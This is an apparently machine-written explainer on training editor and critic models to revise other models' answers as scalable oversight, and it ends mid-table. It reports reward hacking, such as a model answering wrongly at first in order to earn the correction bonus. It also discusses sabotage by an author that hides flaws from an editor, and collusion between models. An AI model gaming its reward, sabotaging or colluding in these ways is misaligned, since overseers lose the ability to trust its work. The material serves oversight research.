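# Training AI models to improve another model's answers as a form of oversight

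## How revising an answer can serve as oversight

Large language models write code, contracts and research reports, and people have to decide whether to rely on that work. A person can't reliably check it by reading it when the model works faster than the person can review or works outside the person's expertise, two situations that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. One such method is to train a second model to revise the first model's answers. The revised answer can replace the original, and the differences between the two can show a person where the original went wrong.

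Definitions of scalable oversight address both the volume of the work and its difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. According to the same paper, there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

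In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that such a contract does what the client wanted. A second AI trained to find flaws could pick out a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines contain a mistake. Ideally, if one model put a subtle flaw into its work that the human would have missed, the other would point it out and explain it. Shah and colleagues had in mind two copies of a model criticising each other, and they offer the idea as part of a research agenda with many open problems. A model that revises the contract would help in much the same way, because it would search for the flaws and the person would check only the few lines it changed.

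### The roles, with an example

Suppose a shop wants a function that takes 10 per cent off every order of at least 100. The model that writes the function is the author model, and its answer, before anyone revises it, is the draft. This draft gives the discount only to orders above 100, so a customer whose order comes to exactly 100 pays 100 when the price should be 90. An editor model receives the task and the draft and returns a revised answer. Here are its changes, with a minus sign before each line it removed and a plus sign before each line it added:

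```
-  if total > 100:
+  if total >= 100:
       total = total * 0.90
-  return round_to_nearest_cent(total)
+  return round_down_to_cent(total)
```

The editor's new comparison corrects the price of orders of exactly 100, but the editor also changed the rounding, which nobody asked for. The draft rounded to the nearest cent, as the rest of the shop's software does, and the revised function rounds down. An order of 120.03 comes to 108.027 after the discount, so the draft returned 108.03 and the revised function returns 108.02. The revised price is a cent too low for every discounted order whose last digit is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

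A critic model describes what is wrong with a draft but does not rewrite it. In the shop example, it might report that an order of exactly 100 gets no discount. A judge is the person, model or test that scores an answer, in training or in use. The overseer is the person or organisation that must decide whether to rely on the answer, in this case the shop. One party can fill several roles. In some of the experiments below, a single model is author, critic and editor.

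If a judge fails the draft, the shop learns that it should distrust the function, but not where to look for the problem. A critic says where the problem is and why it is one, but may be vague or mistaken. An editor proposes a specific alternative, which the shop can test by running both versions on an order of 100 and comparing the results. But an edit comes without a reason unless the editor adds one, and it can combine a good change with a bad one, as it does here.

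Editing also requires more of a model than judging does. Much of the optimism about scalable oversight rests on the idea that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay from OpenAI's alignment researchers, put the gap between what the company's human workers could write and what they could evaluate at roughly two to three orders of magnitude of training compute, on one older set of tasks. It also says scalable oversight is unavailable for tasks where evaluation is no easier than generation. An editor benefits less from this gap than a judge does, because it has to produce a correct answer as well as recognise a wrong one, though it starts from the draft and may need to change only one character.

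### Three uses of an edit

The simplest use is to replace the draft with the revised answer. The overseer doesn't need to understand either version, but the editor must repair more than it damages. This can be measured with the fix rate, which is the share of flawed drafts that the editor makes correct, and the breakage rate, which is the share of sound drafts that it makes wrong. The discount function counts as a failure to fix because it is still wrong after the edit, even though the original error is gone. Replacement also moves the overseer's trust from the author to the editor. That matters most in research on AI control, which prepares for models that may be working against the people who run them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) lists "trusted editing" among the techniques of that field, in which a trusted model rewrites an untrusted model's output before anything executes.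 The arrangement fails under collusion, which is when an editor or critic deliberately lets an author's flaw pass, or adds one, to further an aim they share.

An edit can also be evidence of a flaw in the draft. The shop owner might never have noticed the `>`, but on seeing it beside `>=` will remember having asked for "at least 100". This works only if the overseer can recognise the flaw once it is pointed out, and if the changes are few enough to read. If the revision rewrote the whole function, the one important change would be hard to find. The overseer must also be willing to reject a change. Shah and colleagues warn of over-reliance: a rater who receives a ready answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the human adds nothing.

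A bad repair does less harm when the revision is used as evidence of a problem than when it replaces the original answer. If the editor had written `> 99`, the code would have wrongly given a discount to an order of 99.50, but the edit would still have shown the owner which line was faulty. An unchanged line is harder to interpret. It may be correct, or it may contain a kind of error that both the author and the editor tend to miss.

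The third use turns the edit into a score for the draft. Write *x* for the task, *y* for the draft, *y′* for the revised answer and *J* for the judge's score. The gain from editing is

*G* = *J*(*x*, *y′*) − *J*(*x*, *y*),

and a large gain suggests that the draft fell well short. Suppose the judge is a set of ten tests, one of which tries an order of exactly 100, while none checks the cents on a discounted order. The draft passes nine, the revision passes ten, and the gain is one tenth. Now add tests for orders of 120.03 and 150.01. The draft passes eleven of twelve and the revision ten, so the same edit has a gain of minus one twelfth. The score is therefore only as good as the judge's comparison of the two versions. It also needs a capable editor, because a small gain can mean a good draft or an editor that found nothing. If a developer trains the author model to keep the gain small, the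 author can get there by writing better drafts or by writing flaws that the editor cannot repair.

All three uses depend on the editor's ability keeping up with the author's. Early evidence on this was mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2022 study of self-critique, which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to critique.

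### Early correctors and revisers

Training a separate model to correct another's output began as a way to get better output, with oversight hardly in view. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, wanted to improve large models that they could not retrain. They collected many attempts at each problem, scored every attempt, and paired worse attempts with better ones. The corrector, which is an editor model in the terms used here, learned to turn the worse member of a pair into the better. The training procedure picked a pair with probability proportional to

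exp( α · [*v*(*y′*) − *v*(*y*)] + β · *s*(*y*, *y′*) ),

where *v* is the quality score and *s* measures how similar the two attempts are. The α term favours large improvements and the β term favours small changes. The corrector's own revisions then joined the pool, and the cycle repeated.

The team tested the method on arithmetic word problems, which the models solved by writing short programs. They ran the corrector on every draft, and then only on drafts they knew were wrong. The difference between the two results comes from correct drafts that the corrector made wrong, so the published percentages are enough to calculate how often it fixed wrong drafts and how often it broke correct ones.

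| Problem set | Drafts correct | Correct after editing every draft | Correct after editing only wrong drafts | Implied fix rate | Implied breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (easiest) | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 98% | 1% |
| Multitask (four arithmetic sets) | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM (hardest) | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17% | 35% |

On the hardest set, the corrector broke about a third of the correct drafts it received. Overall accuracy still rose because nearly all the drafts were wrong. The corrector probably broke correct drafts because its training never showed it a program that it should leave alone. A program scored 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, and the second program in each training pair had to score higher than the first, so every example began with a wrong draft.

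Another experiment by Welleck and colleagues fits that reading. They gave the corrector written feedback, which included the word "Correct" whenever the program was right. On the middle problem set, the accuracy lost by editing every draft instead of only the wrong ones fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.6. However, the model that wrote the feedback could see the true solutions, and an overseer with those solutions would not need an editor.

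The corrector could also improve the answers of a much stronger model. With 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the score of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size from 36.8% to 45.0% on the hardest set. This is encouraging for oversight, where the checker may well be weaker than the model it checks. But the test again let the corrector change only wrong drafts, so the result doesn't account for any correct answers it would have made wrong. Later systems, including Aligner, a small model trained to correct the answers of larger ones, also used one model to write answers and another to correct them.

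Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, brought revision closer to supervision. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted AI to help people supervise AI, an aim they called "scaling supervision". In the first stage of the method, a model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. It then criticises its answer using a written principle, drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and rewrites the answer. The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each prompt and fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, a process that doesn't require users to see either the drafts or the revisions.

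Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference to the harmlessness score. An edit can therefore improve an answer even when the stated reason for it is wrong. This doesn't matter if the edit only replaces the draft, but it is a problem if an overseer wants to learn from the explanation. They also scored successive revisions with models trained on human preferences, and found that harmlessness rose with each round while helpfulness fell. The editing instructions covered only one kind of fault and did nothing to protect the rest of the answer.

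They also said that the whole programme depends on the supervisor's abilities growing in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor itself staying aligned with its developers' goals.

### Training an editor against sabotage

The flaws in Welleck's experiments were unintentional. In sabotage, the author or editor model introduces flaws deliberately, and an editor that can handle ordinary mistakes may not catch flaws that are deliberately hidden. A direct test would train an editor against an author model that is rewarded when a flaw gets past the editor, and would include sound drafts so that the editor could not assume every draft was flawed. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

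In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up the right contest, but with a critic in place of an editor. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, the "sneaky generator", turned a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one. To ensure that the error mattered, the altered step counted only if another model succeeded at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one. A second copy, the critic, tried to detect the error but never had to write a repair. The winner of each round gained a point and the loser lost one. The critic also trained on sound steps, so it could not win by objecting to everything. Its accuracy on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

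Work on code repair trains models to fix flaws, but does not hide the flaws from them. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them. A planted flaw is an error put into an answer on purpose, so that testers know it is there. The fixer received the output of the failing tests, which showed that a bug existed and gave a good hint about its location. The bug writer was rewarded for bugs of middling difficulty, which the fixer repaired on some attempts but not others. A bug that passed every test counted as invalid and was penalized, so the fixer never saw the kind of flaw a saboteur would most want to write. Practice on planted bugs also transferred poorly at first, as the fixer got better at repairing bugs written by language models but worse at repairing bugs written by people. Adding a reference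 set of 900 bugs from people and models, and rewarding the bug writer for producing similar ones, raised the average fix rate by 7 percentage points over the method without these additions.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the bug writer hides each bug by deleting or weakening the tests that would expose it. The fixer then receives those same tests as its specification, so the repair is hard, but the fixer does not have to discover that a bug exists. *SWE-growth* (2026) also pairs a model that injects bugs with one that fixes them, and its stated aim is to improve the repair of real software issues. Anyone arguing that a trained editor would catch sabotage has to build the case from partial evidence like this, starting with what the training reward encourages an editor to learn.

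## What theory says an editor will learn, and when editing does harm

### The reward for a revision

In the simplest form of training, the editor receives a task *x* and a draft *y* and returns a revised answer *y′*. A judge scores *y′*, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring revisions more likely. The reward can be the score itself, *J*(*x*, *y′*), or the gain over the draft, *J*(*x*, *y′*) − *J*(*x*, *y*). The gain may seem fairer because it gives an editor no credit for returning an excellent draft unchanged.

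As long as the author model stays the same, however, both rewards favour the same edits. The average gain is

E[*J*(*x*, *y′*) − *J*(*x*, *y*)] = E[*J*(*x*, *y′*)] − E[*J*(*x*, *y*)],

where E stands for the average over tasks and drafts. The editor determines *y′* but has no influence on *y*, so the last term is a constant. Suppose a draft of the shop's discount function passes 11 of 12 tests, and the editor might return a version that passes 12 or a version that passes 10. The scores are 12/12 and 10/12, and the gains are +1/12 and −1/12. The better version leads by 2/12 under either reward.

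Some training methods cancel the constant automatically. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic model while keeping the author model fixed. They rewarded the critic when the author's program passed its tests after the author revised it using the critique. For each draft, they sampled a group of critiques and measured how far each one's reward was above or below the group average. Subtracting the draft's own score from every reward would lower the average by the same amount, so these differences would stay the same.

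A developer can't make an editor more careful with sound drafts just by switching the reward to the gain. If the judge marks answers right or wrong, then under either reward, fixing a flawed draft earns one point and breaking a sound one loses one point, compared with leaving the draft alone. To make the editor more careful, the developer has to penalize breakages more heavily and include enough sound drafts in training for the penalty to matter.

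### Flaws the judge cannot see

Training rewards the editor according to the judge's score, *J* = *V* + *e*, where *V* is the answer's true quality and *e* is the judge's error. If the editor repairs a flaw the judge can detect, *V* and *J* both rise, and training reinforces the repair. If the judge can't detect the flaw, repairing it raises *V* but not *J*, so training doesn't teach the editor to find such flaws or to avoid adding them. A change that only looks like an improvement raises *J* by raising *e*, with no change in *V*, and training reinforces it as strongly as a real repair.

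In the discount example, the ten tests that never check the cents give the edit the same score with or without its rounding change. Training on those tests will therefore never discourage the editor from changing the rounding, however long it continues.

However, an editor's skills may generalise. An editor that learns to check boundary conditions in well-tested code will probably check them in untested code too, and so repair some flaws that its judge would have missed. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a judge's mistakes carry over to new cases. In its 814 training runs, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

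A judge's doubts about a whole category carried over much more strongly. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The trained model refused to answer 98% of the former-state questions it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. Yue and Vance also set the twelve verdicts by hand, using a grader that accepted as many answers as a true answer key would. The refusal rate on former-state questions was 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges shared the doubt.

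These models were answering questions, not editing drafts, so the result only suggests what may happen with editors. A judge's scattered mistakes may do little lasting damage, but a judge that consistently misses one kind of flaw could leave the editor unreliable on flaws of that kind. Adding judges would help only if they miss different kinds of flaw.

There is also good evidence that models learn changes that only look better. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria err mostly by accepting too much. On science questions, one weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%, using the verdicts of a panel of leading models as the standard. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers deliberately put eight biases into judges, and models in training exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.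 *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a similar failure without training, in essays that a language model revised repeatedly in response to its own scores.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that a judge's consistent errors sometimes only slow progress, but can also make true performance level off below what a perfect judge would produce, or make training collapse. We would expect performance to level off once an editor has learned to repair every kind of flaw its judge can detect.

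Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, observed the effects of these incentives in a code editor. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair programs and rewarded it only for passing tests. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. When the model was given 200 correct programs, the share it left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5% during training. Like the corrector that Welleck and colleagues trained, it had seen no training examples that started from correct work. In a larger evaluation, the trained editor changed more correct programs than the untrained one but broke slightly fewer, 17.8% against 19.3%. This fits the argument, because the reward penalized damage that tests detect but did not penalize needless changes. The breakage figures also count only damage that tests detect.

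### Training the author and editor together

The gain becomes a dangerous reward once the author model can respond to it. If a developer trains both models on the gain, the models can increase it by making the revision better or the draft worse. Suppose the author writes a discount function that passes 11 of 12 tests. The editor can then gain at most 1/12. If the author returns an empty function instead, an editor that can write the whole thing gains 12/12, which is twelve times the reward for the same finished function.

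*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) warned that a single model that answers and then corrects itself could learn to give wrong first answers so that it can fix them. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that, after about 200 training steps, a model began to do this on questions it had already solved. In one geometry problem, the model worked out that a line was 10 units long and noted that this was option B. It then answered D, changed the answer to B, and received the full reward.

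Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right, and 0 if they are wrong. The four reward values that Ding and colleagues used in that experiment then reduce to *r*₂ − *r*₁/4, which penalizes a right first answer less than the gain does. For any given first answer, this creates the same incentive as rewarding the second answer alone, but a model that controls both answers earns a quarter of a point more by starting with a wrong one. The table compares several rewards of this form.

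| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right, then right | Bonus for a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone: *r*₂ − *r*₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cho and colleagues: *r*₂ − *r*₁/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ding and colleagues: *r*₂ − *r*₁/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second answer alone: *r*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answers: *r*₁ + *r*₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Cho and colleagues designed their reward to stop the first answer from getting worse. At the weight they chose, it halves the bonus for a wrong first answer, but the remaining bonus is still larger than the one Ding and colleagues' model exploited. Cho and colleagues' models had only about a billion parameters and rarely changed an answer before training, so they may have been too weak to learn to exploit it.

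The usual remedy is to prevent the editor's reward from influencing the author's draft. In the first stage of their final method, Ding and colleagues treated the first answer as fixed text and trained the model only on its correction. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training code models, measures improvement against programs recorded beforehand, which the model can't make worse. With two separate models, a developer could reward the author for the draft and the editor for the revision. But Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model trained on a fixed set of first attempts got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own new ones.

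Another remedy is to reward a good first answer highly enough. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge the argument and then answer again. They report seeing the exploit in their own code. Their final reward includes a bonus for reaching the right answer when both the first answer and the counter-argument were wrong. With their published reward weights, a model that takes this route earns at most 2.4 points, the same as if it were right throughout, so it gains nothing from a deliberate mistake. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

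An author could learn this trick without sharing any aim with the editor, so it isn't collusion in the sense used here.

### A penalty on large edits

A natural way to stop needless changes is to charge for them:

*R* = *J*(*x*, *y′*) − *c* · *d*(*y*, *y′*),

where *d* is the number of lines that the editor changes and *c* is the charge per line. Suppose *c* is 0.01 and the judge is a set of twelve tests that ignore the cents. Correcting the comparison in the discount function wins one more test, worth 0.083, and costs 0.01. The rounding change wins nothing and costs 0.01, so the editor should learn to leave it out.

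The same charge discourages some repairs that the answer needs. If passing one more test takes 20 changed lines, the repair adds 0.083 to the editor's score and the charge subtracts 0.20, so the editor scores higher by leaving the flaw in place. Repairing a flaw that the judge can't see would earn nothing even without the charge, and with it the editor loses points. An author that wanted a flaw to survive could spread it over many lines to increase the charge for repairing it.

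Edit size is also a poor guide to whether an edit works. Zhan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14 between making a smaller edit and passing the tests. Over-editing is still a problem, though. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 over-edit, and that reinforcement learning could reduce this.

Researchers have tried to design penalties that limit edit size without discouraging necessary edits. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) penalizes edit size only when the model already repairs a given program often enough, and then only on successful repairs. Zhan and colleagues found that, compared with training on tests alone, this penalty reduced their smallest model's average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.7. The pass rate fell from 55.1% to 53.3% for that model and from 63.9% to 59.3% for a medium-sized one, but rose from 76.3% to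 77.3% for the largest. However, every bug in that test affected a single line, which is the easiest case for a penalty on size.

*CROCODIL* (2026) addresses large repairs by comparing the model's edit with a human developer's edit for the same task, so a long edit is penalized little if the developer's was also long. PreciseCoder, Zhan and colleagues' method, rewards the share of changed lines that the repair needed. It reduced the smallest model's edits to 3.0 lines, while the pass rate, 55.3%, was about the same as with training on tests alone. The model also left 48% of correct programs untouched instead of 19%. Both methods need a known good repair for every training example. Such repairs exist for planted flaws and old bug fixes, but not for kinds of sabotage that nobody has thought to plant.

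### When editing adds more flaws than it removes

Even a well-trained editor will sometimes damage a sound draft, and whether that matters depends on how many drafts are sound. Let *p* be the share of drafts with a flaw, *f* the fix rate and *b* the breakage rate. After editing, the flawed answers are the flawed drafts that the editor failed to fix plus the sound drafts that it broke:

flaw rate after editing = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

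If an editor fixes 60% of flawed drafts and breaks 2% of sound ones, and 100 of 1,000 drafts are flawed, it will fix 60 of those 100 and break 18 of the 900 sound ones. That leaves 58 flawed answers, so editing reduces the share of flawed answers from 10% to 5.8%.

If the same editor gets 1,000 drafts from a better author, with a flaw rate of 1%, it fixes 6 of the 10 flawed drafts and breaks about 20 of the 990 sound ones. The flaw rate rises from 1% to about 2.4%, so the overseer would have done better to leave the drafts alone.

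Editing helps when it fixes more drafts than it breaks, so that *pf* > (1 − *p*)*b*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p* = *b* / (*f* + *b*).

For this editor it is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. If fewer drafts than that contain a flaw, editing everything adds flaws overall.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any step that revises an answer. To break even when 75% of drafts are correct, an editor's fix rate must be at least 3 times its breakage rate. When 95% are correct, it must be at least 19 times, so an editor that damages more than about 5% of correct drafts lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. As expected, self-correction on *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where the first answers were most likely to be right.

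Accuracy before and after editing isn't enough to work out *f* and *b*. Reitich discusses a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 problems and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 might have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken seventeen.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that repeated revision brings accuracy towards a fixed level. That level corresponds to a flaw rate of *b*/(*f* + *b*), the same break-even point, so repeating the edit doesn't get around the limit. With the editor above, drafts that start with a flaw rate of 10% improve to 5.8%, 4.2% and 3.6% over three rounds, while drafts that start at 1% worsen to 2.4%, 2.9% and 3.1%.

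Checking the edits can lower the break-even point. Suppose the overseer tests each revision and goes back to the draft if the test finds that the revision broke something. If the test catches nine in ten breakages and rejects no good repairs, the effective breakage rate falls to 0.2% and the break-even point falls to 0.002/0.602, or about 0.33%.

| Flaw rate of drafts | After editing | After editing with the check |
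|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.33% | 2.1% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.24% |

A check that also rejected half the good repairs would still lower the break-even point to about 0.66%. It is harder to find a check that detects the breakages the editor's training missed. A check that uses the same tests as the training judge will catch few breakages, because training has already taught the editor to avoid the ones those tests detect.

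Another option is to edit only suspicious drafts. Suppose 1% of drafts are flawed, and a monitor flags a tenth of all drafts, including half of the flawed ones. The flaw rate among flagged drafts is then 5%, which is above the break-even point, and editing only those drafts lowers the overall rate to about 0.9%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this kind of selection on open models, with mixed results. On reading questions, revising everything reduced one model's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On questions about causes, revising everything raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision lost the whole improvement because the selector never chose a useful revision.

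All these calculations hold the fix rate constant as authors improve, which may overstate how much the editor helps. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. In its tests, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which a second look can often catch, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's errors. If better drafts reduced the fix rate from 60% to 20%, the break-even point would rise from 3.2% to 9.1% while the drafts' flaw rate fell.

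### Rare flaws that do great harm

Counting every flaw equally makes little sense for sabotage, which may be very rare and very costly. Let *H* be the harm from a flaw in the draft and *h* the harm from a flaw that the editor adds by accident. Editing then reduces the expected harm when

*p* · *f* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *b* · *h*.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains sabotage, which does 100 units of harm, while each accidental mistake by an editor does 1 unit. Ignoring ordinary mistakes in the drafts, the expected harm over 1,000 unedited drafts is 100 units. An editor with a 60% fix rate and a 2% breakage rate reduces the expected harm from sabotage to 40 units and adds about 20 units through its own mistakes, for a total of about 60. Editing therefore raises the number of flawed answers from 1 to about 20 but reduces the expected harm by about 40%.

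That result depends on the editor's fix rate for sabotage. A saboteur can choose flaws that the editor is likely to miss, and training gives the editor no practice at removing flaws that its judge couldn't detect. If the fix rate for sabotage is 10%, the total is 110 units and editing does more harm than good. The break-even fix rate is about 20%. Adding the check that catches nine in ten breakages lowers the break-even rate to about 2%, so even a weak editor could be worth using with a good check.

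A breakage can also matter more than a fix. In a mature payment system, a new bug may do far more harm than the small fault the editor set out to repair. Zhang's formula for deciding when to revise includes a weight for this, along with the cost of running the model again, but in the experiments Zhang weights fixes and breakages equally.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* uses a personal example to support the idea that checking is easier than producing. When a colleague proposed a new alignment method, the writer quickly saw that it was worth pursuing, but probably would not have thought of it independently. However, recognising a promising idea doesn't require ruling out every flaw in it.

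A judge needs to find only one flaw to reject an answer, but an editor must find and fix them all. Suppose a draft has three flaws, and a model has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. As a judge, it will find at least one flaw and reject the draft 99.2% of the time. As an editor, it will find all three only 51.2% of the time. If it also repairs only 90% of the flaws it finds, it will return a fully correct answer 37.3% of the time. In practice, finding one flaw is less independent of finding another, since a model that overlooks one rounding error will probably overlook the next.

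The judge loses most of its advantage over the editor when the draft has only one flaw. The same model would reject the draft 80% of the time and repair it 72% of the time. A careful saboteur would therefore plant one flaw rather than three. Accepting an answer is also harder than rejecting one, because the judge, like the editor, has to rule out every flaw. When an overseer needs to rely on the answer, the relevant comparison is between editing and accepting. A partial repair can still be evidence that the author needs a closer look.

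Experiments also suggest that judging and repairing are partly separate skills. Xie and colleagues first trained their critic on critiques written with knowledge of the test results. Its score for telling working programs from broken ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6 out of 100, but programs revised on its advice passed no more often than before (8.4%). Reinforcement learning then raised the pass rate to 11.8%, while the score for telling programs apart rose only to 69.1.

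In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments, the trained models kept a correct first answer about 89% of the time when a challenger argued for a wrong one. When both the first answer and the challenger's were wrong, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time. Part of that gap must come from the questions, since those that two models get wrong are harder. An editor given a flawed draft also sees no correct answer, though the draft may need only a small change.

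## Experiments that train models to correct or critique

Some of the methods below train a model to correct another model's answers, and others train it only to critique them. The difference matters for oversight because, after a critique, the model whose work is in doubt still has to make the correction.

### Aligner

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained editor models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to make chatbot answers more helpful, harmless and honest. Each training example contained a question, an answer and a corrected answer. Open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna answered about 27,000 questions, and GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised the answers according to written principles. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged, so the editors, unlike Welleck and colleagues' corrector, saw drafts that they should leave alone.

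In a warm-up stage, the editor learned only to copy drafts. It then learned from the corrections by minimizing

−E[log μ(*y′* | *y*, *x*)],

where μ is the probability that the editor gives to the corrected answer *y′* after reading the question *x* and the draft *y*. This is ordinary supervised learning, without a reward. The author model stays frozen and the editor needs only its text, so one editor can serve many authors, including commercial models whose parameters are secret.

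The team ran the same editors on the answers of eleven author models. On two sets of safety questions, the 7B editor improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The 68.9% figure for helpfulness in the paper's abstract matches the average for two other test sets, on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries. The editor also improved the answers of GPT-4, a far more capable model, by 17.5% in helpfulness and 26.9% in harmlessness. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers instead, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, more than with the editor, but harmlessness rose by only 15.3%.

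Truthfulness improved less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all three editors made GPT-4's answers slightly less reliable, by 0.2% to 1.2%, but improved the answers of most weaker models. This makes sense if a small editor can learn to make answers safer or less evasive but lacks the knowledge to correct a stronger model's facts.

Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the editor's internal activity that tracks how much the editor changes a draft. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output almost linearly between copying the draft and rewriting it heavily. In principle, a developer could use this to make an editor change less when most drafts are already good.

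### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner corrects an answer only after the first model has finished it, and by then an early mistake may have shaped the rest of the answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects one sentence at a time. The first model writes a sentence, a second model copies or rewrites it, and the first model continues from the corrected text until the answer is complete.

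Each training example contains a question, the answer so far, the author's next sentence and a corrected version of that sentence. Larger models, including GPT-4, wrote the corrections following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." The training objective is the same as Aligner's, but applied to a single sentence.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a 2B editor improved the answers of the 70B Llama 2 chat model by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. On competition mathematics, an 8B editor raised the accuracy of the 70B Llama 3 model by 3.5%. A 70B editor did little better, raising it by about 3.6% after fifteen rounds of correction and 4.1% after five more. This suggests that the Llama 3 model already had most of the mathematical skill and needed redirecting at only a few points. On general questions, however, helpfulness began to fall after many rounds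 because the answers became too long.

This method gives an overseer a list of small changes but no complete draft to compare with the final answer, because the author never finishes its own version. The editor also has to judge each sentence before the author writes the next one. In code, a line that looks harmless may become a flaw only when a later line uses it.

### Training a critic on whether the revision works

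A good critique is harder to define than a good edit. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) measured a critique by its effect on the revised answer. A frozen GPT-3 wrote and revised the answers. The critic, a model less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3, first learned to imitate example critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when GPT-3's revision shared more words and phrases with a reference answer.

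The tasks were planning everyday actions, summarizing stories and sorting lists of words. The trained critic improved results by up to 10% in relative terms over other ways of producing critiques. Most lists in the sorting task were already in order. For these, the critique given to GPT-3 was that the list was already sorted, so the critic got practice at approving correct work.

However, word overlap is a weak measure of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a summary says that a man "was betrayed by his father Bill", when Bill was his friend. Correcting this replaces only one word, so the reward barely changes, even though the summary had the central fact wrong.

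Xie and colleagues instead rewarded their critic when the revised program passed its tests. Their method, CTRL, uses 18,820 programming problems and a 32B coding model. A frozen copy of the model writes the programs, and another copy is trained as the critic. To produce example critiques, they gave the model hints based on the test results. The hint was to praise the draft briefly if it passed, and to suggest starting again if it failed every test. If the draft failed only some tests, the hint contained the exact error. The critic learned to write such critiques without the hints before reinforcement learning began. In use, the critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict without access to tests, and revision stops once the verdict is "correct".

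The published results give repaired and broken programs as shares of all problems, so readers can calculate the fix and breakage rates. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, 7.9% of the author model's drafts were correct before revision.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Implied fix rate | Implied breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
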